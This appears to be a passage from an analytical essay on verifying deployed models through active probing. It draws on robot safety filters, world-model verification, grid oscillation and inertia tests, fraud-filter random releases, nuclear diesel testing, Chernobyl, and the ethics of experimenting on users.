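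*Multi-Objective Adaptation After Deployment* (2026) argues that robots in remote places should evaluate new behaviour inside a world model, because they may have few opportunities for safe experiments. It names keeping that model accurate as a key challenge. Trials run inside the model can't keep it accurate, because the model itself generates their outcomes.

### After training ends

A deployed model is falsifiable only if the data collected while it is in use can reveal its errors. The table shows when the main methods choose actions to gain information.

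| Method | When it probes | Setting | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhija and colleagues' OpAx | Training | Simulation | Planning with the learned model |
| As and colleagues' ActSafe | Training | Simulation, including a change of dynamics | Pursuit of the task, with model updates |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues' method | Training | Simulation | Use of a certified set of controls |
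| *EMPIRIC* | Before the test task | Simulation and a real robot | Carrying out the task |
| Cao and Bansal's safety filter | Never | Simulation and a real robot | Monitoring of forecast errors during operation |

Good exploration during training shows that a model was accurate at that time, in the places explored. If the operators in the running example then switch off the dither, they will not notice a later change from model A to model B.

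Cao and Bansal's filter is designed to run during deployment. It compares the world model's predicted state with the state inferred from the latest observation, and maintains a radius that the prediction error should exceed in about 20% of steps. Each time the error exceeds the radius, the algorithm lowers its allowance for further misses by 0.04. Otherwise, it raises the allowance by 0.01. A lower allowance gives a wider radius, so the radius widens quickly when forecasts get worse, up to a fixed maximum. The filter evaluates each proposed action by the worst state within the radius and switches to a safety policy if that state is too dangerous.

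This was enough to save the car in the slippery zone. Cao and Bansal also replayed recorded trajectories on a real robot arm that tips a tomato into a bin, in 480 runs across four filters. When the world model received delayed images, the best rival filter rescued half as many failing runs as theirs. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, a filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures. But it often classified the robot's state as unfamiliar and stalled, which shows that disagreement can be too high as well as too low.

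The filter has no probes and learns only from the actions the robot takes anyway, so it would also miss a change from A to B under the plain policy. Cao and Bansal describe the method as reactive and say it has no formal safety guarantee.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that when a model keeps learning in service, safety interventions can corrupt its training data if the log contains the proposed action instead of the executed one. In the running example, suppose the controller proposes a probe of 3 from y = 0 and a safety filter reduces it to 2. If b is 1.5, the average output is 3. If the log records the probe as 3, the data would appear to confirm model A, which has b = 1.

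Updates can also make a model forget what it once predicted correctly. According to a survey by Wang and colleagues, studies of continual learning measure whether agents retain their skills, which doesn't show that their behaviour stays safe. The survey separates evidence about a model's predictions, the plans based on them, the resulting behaviour and sustained operation. Success at one level does not establish success at the next. In one experiment it cites, forecast errors revealed unexpected forces on a real quadcopter but did not show that the aircraft could recover in time.

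Wang and colleagues also propose a test that could help operators choose probes. They call a model error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as whether a plan is permissible. Replacing A with B does not change the verdict on the deployed gain of 0.5, but it reverses the one on the emergency gain of 1.6. Ensemble disagreement does not distinguish these cases, so an explorer may probe uncertainties that affect no decision.

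### Verifying AI systems against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for using a world model to prove that an AI system is safe. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

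The proof holds only "relative to the world model". If model B is true, a proof that the emergency policy is stable under model A is still mathematically valid, but the real system is unstable. Wang and colleagues likewise note that any formal guarantee holds only under its assumptions about the state, the dynamics and the disturbances. They add that a safety mechanism that blocks dangerous actions does not certify the learned model behind it.

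Safety filters for robots already apply a limited form of this idea by checking each action against a learned world model, but such a check can inherit the model's errors. One filter in Cao and Bansal's comparison becomes stricter when its safety estimate disagrees with its own later estimates. In the slippery zone, the measured disagreement stayed at zero for several steps because both estimates came from training in the same wrong model. Comparing predictions with real observations avoids this problem but is still passive monitoring. Brogat-Motte and colleagues' method for certifying controls has a similar limit. Its certificate describes the system during training, and the method doesn't test later whether the certificate still holds.

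An active test would be a condition for approval. In the running example, the verifier could withhold approval of the emergency policy until the deployed policy has run with dither of 0.3 long enough for the data to favour A over B by 1,000 to 1. Approval would then have to depend on continued probing, because the system could change to B the next day.

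## Probing systems already in service

Operators in some older industries already have to keep probing their systems to keep them in service. US nuclear plants must start their emergency generators regularly, and the operators of the western North American grid have sent test signals through it every year since 1999. Published procedures, trial results and accident reports describe how large such probes are, what precautions operators take and what damage some probes have done.

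### Test signals on the western grid

Distant groups of generators can swing against each other through the lines that connect them. In western North America, generators in Canada and the Pacific Northwest swing against those in Southern California and the desert Southwest. WECC, the body that coordinates that grid, reports in *Modes of Inter-Area Oscillations* (2013) that these swings can fail to die out when the grid is under stress, creating a risk of outages like that of 10 August 1996.

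Engineers vary the power on the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line from the Celilo converter station in Oregon to Los Angeles, to measure how quickly power swings on the grid die out. The Bonneville Power Administration's *PDCI Probing and Chief Joseph Brake Test Plan* (2025) schedules one test day in June, when hydroelectric output is high, and one in September, when thermal plants supply more of the power.

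The main signal changes the line's power by up to 20 MW in either direction, which is less than 2% of the flow because the line must be carrying more than 1,000 MW. Operators first apply a ten-second step each way to check the equipment, then 100 seconds of a noise-like signal and a few cycles of sine waves. Later they play the 100-second signal twelve times in a row. Averaging the twelve responses reduces random fluctuations by a factor of about 3.5. *Probing Signal Design for Power System Identification*, a 2010 paper on earlier tests, treats the choice of signal as a key part of the experiment because the outputs have to contain a lot of information about the swings.

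Finally, the operators switch on a braking resistor. Slides from NASPI (2008), a North American initiative on grid measurement, list it at 1,400 MW for half a second and describe earlier tests that used short bursts of 125 MW.

The plan devotes more space to precautions than to signals. Before a test, no monitor may show an oscillation. The main north-south swing must have damping above 9%, a level at which a swing loses about 43% of its size in each cycle. When the line between British Columbia and Alberta is out of service, a related swing must instead have damping above 5%. Bonneville notifies the other operators on the grid the day before. Any disturbance during a probe ends the test at once, and the test director can suspend it if the operators are too busy.

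Because testing starts only when the damping already looks good, it yields no direct data on the weakly damped states that can lead to outages. Engineers still have to extrapolate to those states or wait for a real disturbance.

The probes have nevertheless had a practical use. In 2009, 2011 and 2012, engineers ran 56 tests to find out whether they could use the same line to suppress the swings. A controller first did this on the live grid in September 2016, and damping of the main north-south swing was significantly better with the controller on than off.

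### Measuring inertia with small pulses

The heavy rotors of generators and motors store energy, which slows down changes in a grid's frequency. Engineers call this inertia. If the grid suddenly loses an amount of power P, its frequency f starts to fall at a rate of

f·P / (2E),

where E is the stored energy. Operators usually estimate E by adding up the generators they know about, but this leaves out many small generators and motors on local networks. They can also calculate it after a large failure, which is a form of passive monitoring.

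Reactive Technologies, a British company, injects small pulses of power into the grid in a repeating pattern and measures how the frequency responds. *Inertia Measurements in the GB Power System*, by Berry, Enas and colleagues, describes a three-week trial on a British island that had lost its cable to the mainland. Two of the paper's four authors worked for the company.

The island's peak demand was about 20 MW, and the pulses were typically 15 kW. With 40 MW-seconds of stored energy, a typical night-time value, such a pulse changes the frequency by only about 0.009 Hz per second. This change is too small to notice among the normal fluctuations, but the repeating pattern makes it measurable.

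The team used the measured inertia to calculate the largest sudden loss of generation that would not push the frequency below 49 Hz, where the grid starts to disconnect customers. This safe loss averaged 1.1 MW and never exceeded 2 MW, while the largest generator could produce 3.5 MW. Three times in the three weeks, a loss of 1.7 to 2.5 MW took the frequency down to 49 Hz or lower. The operator has since recalibrated its models and improved its procedures.

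The three failures would have exposed the danger even without the pulses. Berry and colleagues defined the safe loss as the one that makes the frequency fall at 0.6 Hz per second. The ratio of an actual loss to the safe loss is therefore the measured rate of fall divided by 0.6, and the inertia cancels out. In the worst failure the frequency fell at 1.75 Hz per second, so the loss was nearly three times the safe one. The pulses added information about the periods without failures. For example, they showed that losing a generator running at 1.5 MW would have been safe only 13% of the time.

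For mainland Britain, the pulses are about 10 MW from peak to peak and require a purpose-built bank of ultracapacitors. *‘Green inertia’ projects and world-first tech tell British energy success story*, from the grid operator NESO, prices the tool at £7.5 million. The operator hopes to recover this by running fewer coal and gas plants as a precaution when its estimates of inertia are low.

In a larger trial in eastern Australia in 2023, a grid battery in Victoria supplied the pulses for 250 hours. *Evaluation of Reactive Technologies Inertia Measurement and Techno-economic Modelling* (Moya and Mancarella, 2024), a report prepared for the company, assesses the trial. Beforehand, the grid operator and the University of Adelaide studied whether the pulses could disrupt the grid or nearby generators, and the battery's manufacturer tested the controls in a laboratory.

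The measured inertia was on average 38% higher than the operator's estimate. The uncertainty of a single measurement ran from about 11% below the measured value to 14% above it, too little to explain the difference. Moya and Mancarella attribute the extra inertia to customers' motors and other equipment, but acknowledge that wrong data about the generators could also explain it. The pulses showed that the estimated total was wrong, but not which part of the model caused the error.

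In Australia the model had erred on the cautious side by underestimating inertia. Moya and Mancarella calculate that relying on the extra inertia could save $99 million to $145 million in new equipment. But the average surplus varied from 14 GW-seconds in the morning to 52 at times of high demand, and it was not measured between 7 and 10 in the evening. An operator who counted on the average would lose the protection of the old, cautious estimate when the surplus was small or unmeasured.

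### Set-point tests on a heated tank

When a process plant has to stay under automatic control, engineers can test it by changing the controller's set-point. Yakut, Barz and colleagues (2013), in *Online Model-Based Redesign of Experiments for Parameter Estimation*, tried this on a temperature-controlled laboratory tank in runs of about an hour. Every 100 seconds, an algorithm updated the model and chose the next set-point and controller gain.

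With randomly chosen steps, only four of the model's five parameters were identifiable. When the algorithm chose steps to minimise the total variance of the estimates, all five were identifiable in each of four runs. The heater stayed within its limit of 90% of full power. The result favours designed probes, but the test used a laboratory tank, where probing could not disrupt production, and Yakut and colleagues assumed that the structure of their model was correct.

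### Letting some blocked payments through

When a fraud filter blocks a payment, nobody learns whether the payment was honest, so the filter's mistakes are hard to detect. The payment company Stripe deals with this by randomly letting through some payments it would otherwise block. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a conference talk by Manapat, then a product manager at Stripe, explains the method using invented figures.

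Suppose the filter scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 with scores above 50. Stripe lets a random 5% of these through and finds that 4,000 of the 5,000 are fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20, so the filter would have stopped about 80,000 frauds and 20,000 honest payments. If another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and got through, the filter catches 80,000 of the 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

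The same weights help train the next model. Without them, as Manapat pointed out in an earlier summary, the new model would learn mainly from the kinds of fraud that the old one missed. In his example, a retrained model looks much worse than its predecessor, despite using the same method and amount of data, because the old filter has changed the data.

Releasing payments at a uniform rate wastes money on obvious fraud. Stripe therefore releases a larger share of payments with scores just above the threshold, where the filter's predictions are least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at a score of 100. A payment released with probability 0.2 counts as five payments. Manapat suggests thinking of the releases as a budget, such as $10,000 a month of deliberately accepted fraud.

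A budget also limits precision. In the uniform example, the estimate of 80,000 frauds has a standard error of about 570. If each fraud costs $50, the 4,000 released frauds cost $200,000. A budget of $10,000 would pay for only about 250 releases, 200 of them fraudulent, and the standard error would rise to about 2,500. That estimate may still be precise enough to judge the filter as a whole, but not to find an error that affects a small group of customers.

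The random release tests even high scores. If the filter released only borderline payments, its operators would never find out that it had begun to give scores of 100 to honest customers.

### Starting emergency diesels

Nuclear plants have diesel generators to power the cooling systems if the grid fails. *Item B-56*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), records that these generators started only about 94% of the time in the 1970s. The NRC wanted 99% from new plants. Regular tests were the obvious way to find unreliable generators. The tests imitated the most demanding emergency, so an engine had to reach full speed within 10 to 12 seconds and full load within 30 to 45 seconds.

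Repeated starts of this kind damaged the engines. In *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability* (1984), a letter to all operators, the NRC concluded that fast starts from cold were causing premature wear and asked how the plants would reduce these starts. *Results of Diesel Generator Aging Study* (Beckjord, 1989) summarises the new rule as one cold fast start every 184 days. Operators could warm and lubricate the engine before the other fast-start tests.

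The tests were also poor at detecting a decline. By Beckjord's account, a fall in reliability from 98% to 92% could take a year or more to observe, and even sensitive criteria detected it only 60% of the time. This is because each test provides little information. If the true reliability is 92%, a test that records only success or failure provides an average of about 0.053 nats of evidence against 98%. At that rate, reaching a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would take about 130 starts, or 11 years of monthly tests.

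Testing more often, the obvious remedy, made the wear worse. Under one proposed rule, two failures in the last 20 starts would trigger more frequent tests. A generator with a reliability of 98% has a 6% chance of at least two failures in 20 starts, and one with 92% has a 48% chance. The rule would miss about half of the weaker generators in any 20 starts and put extra wear on those it identified. These extra tests can cause the fault they are meant to detect, unlike stronger dither on a steady loop.

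Beckjord recommended gentler and more informative tests. The engine would take about 30 seconds to reach full speed and 5 to 30 minutes to reach full load. Staff would then record about 50 quantities, such as temperatures and pressures, three times. Each monthly test would yield about 150 readings instead of a single success or failure, which might reveal a developing fault before it stopped the engine. Beckjord also advised against dismantling engines just to inspect them, because failures became more likely after routine overhauls.

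However, a slow start does not reproduce an emergency start. The experts Beckjord consulted thought a slow start tested every component adequately, except possibly the relays that connect the loads in sequence, which staff could test separately. Relying on their judgement means using a model of how engines fail in place of a direct test. An occasional fast start keeps that model testable but causes some wear.

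### Chernobyl

The test at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was meant to show whether a turbine still spinning after a loss of power could drive pumps until the emergency diesels took over. According to an operator's account in Nuclear Engineering International, earlier tests had given unsatisfactory results.

The first international report on the Chernobyl accident blamed the staff almost entirely, partly for disabling protections. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) corrected this account. The staff had blocked the emergency cooling system, but the rules allowed this with the chief engineer's approval, which they had, and it did not affect the accident. They had also blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines, as the procedures required at low power. If that shutdown had operated, it might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier.

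The departure from the planned conditions mattered more. The programme specified a thermal power of 700 MW, but power had fallen to 30 MW during the preparations, and the staff could raise it only to about 200 MW. They changed the test on the spot and went ahead. By then they had withdrawn almost all the control rods, and the cooling water was close to boiling where it entered the core. In that state, more steam raised the power, which produced more steam. The design documents had described the effect of steam on power as negative in normal operation, but later calculations showed that it could be strongly positive.

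The backup plan, an emergency shutdown, was faulty too. When fully withdrawn control rods began to drop into the core, their graphite ends pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly increased the reaction there. The IAEA thinks the shutdown probably made the power surge destructive, though nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

Engineers had discovered this fault in the rods at another plant, Ignalina, in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but none followed. The data had therefore already shown that a shutdown does not always reduce power, but the staff ran the test as if it always did.

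The IAEA says that a test that cannot go as planned should stop until a prepared review has assessed any change. Bonneville's entry conditions and stop rules have the same purpose. Chernobyl's test was also dangerous because its planners focused mainly on the turbine, and a probe of one component can push the rest of the system into a state that nobody has analysed.

### When people are part of the system

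A grid operator can keep a probe within normal fluctuations so that customers never notice it, but a random decision about a person may cause that person a real loss. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) apply three principles from research ethics to AI systems that automatically experiment on their users: respecting people's autonomy, keeping risk low and distributing it fairly. They consider the ethical questions urgent because these concern critical infrastructure that many people depend on, such as transport and healthcare. They add that the risks had received too little attention, although developers were already trying such techniques on a massive scale.

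Consent is the hardest of these to obtain. jefftk (2019), in *Experiments and Consent*, a blog post prompted by objections to self-driving tests on public roads, notes that most fields outside medicine and academia neither require consent nor usually ask for it. The chapter *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* likewise observes that most companies learn from people without asking their consent to a particular study. This practice isn't fair merely because it is common, but strictly requiring consent would rule out many useful probes. In the fraud example, a company can ask merchants to agree in their contracts, but it can't ask the person whose card has been stolen because it doesn't yet know about the theft.

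When consent is impossible, compensation and limits on harm matter more. A monthly budget caps the total loss but doesn't settle who pays. Manapat explains that after an ordinary fraud the merchant has to return the money. If the payment company releases a suspicious payment to test its own filter, it should cover any loss itself. It could also cap the loss per person by never releasing payments above, for example, $500, but it couldn't test its model on larger payments.

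Fairness can conflict with learning when groups differ in size. Suppose a filter blocks 95,000 payments from one group and 5,000 from another, and the company wants to know equally precisely how often it wrongly blocks each group. It has to release about the same number from both. If it releases 250 from each, the release rate is 0.26% for the large group and 5% for the small one. Honest customers in the small group benefit, but merchants who serve them face 19 times the rate of deliberately released fraud. Reimbursing the merchants removes most of the unfairness, while equal release rates would leave the company knowing much less about the smaller group.

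Letting the algorithm choose whom to test can also lead to discrimination. *Ethical Bandits* (2017) uses data from randomised trials at Yahoo to study how far standard bandit algorithms disadvantage minorities, and what is lost by preventing this. It proposes randomly hiding sensitive information about users while the algorithm learns. Group membership hidden from the algorithm can still be shown to an auditor, who needs it to check whether the errors fall mainly on one group.

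Leaving a model untested also harms people. In Manapat's example, the filter refuses 20,000 legitimate payments, and without random releases nobody could count them. The customers who made those payments never agreed to the filter's errors either. This is a good reason to probe, but a company still has to show that the test could lead it to change the model and that a smaller or better-compensated test would not be enough.

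### How far the cases can be compared

The table shows how much the probes vary. The payment figures are Manapat's invented ones.

| System | Probe | Main safeguard | Discovery | Cost or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific DC Intertie | 20 MW for 20 minutes, then 1,400 MW for half a second | Entry conditions and an immediate stop | How well grid-wide swings die out | Two test days in 2025 |
| British island grid | 15 kW pulses | Pulses hidden in normal fluctuations | Losing the largest generator at full output was never safe | A load bank for three weeks |
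| Australian grid | Battery pulses for 250 hours | Studies and laboratory tests beforehand | 38% more inertia than estimated | Use of a large battery |
| Payment filter | 5% of blocked payments | A loss budget and fewer releases at high scores | 20,000 honest payments blocked | 4,000 frauds let through |
| Emergency diesels | Full speed in 10 to 12 seconds | From 1984, fewer cold starts | Generators that failed to start | Premature wear |
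| Chernobyl | Turbine run-down at 200 MW of reactor power | An emergency shutdown with a design fault | Faults that specialists already knew about | Destruction of the reactor |

Few of these cases have a control group. A later NRC document reports that emergency diesels across the industry were 98% reliable, up from 94% in the 1970s. But operators had also improved maintenance, training and equipment, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of gentler tests. Engineers could switch the damping controller on the Pacific DC Intertie on and off and compare the results, but that comparison measures the benefit of the controller, not of the 56 probing tests that preceded it.

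Published results also cover only some of the probes that operators have run. Bonneville Power Administration's *System News & Studies* page lists plans for its main series of tests in 13 years, but a summary of results for only one test day, in August 2008. Much of the published evidence on inertia pulses comes from the company that sells them or from work done for it. Operators have little reason to write a paper about a probe that tripped a generator or revealed nothing, whereas a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl leads to several official inquiries.

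The cases therefore can't show how often probes do harm. Even with a complete record of 50 test days without an outage, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of an outage would be almost 6% per test day.
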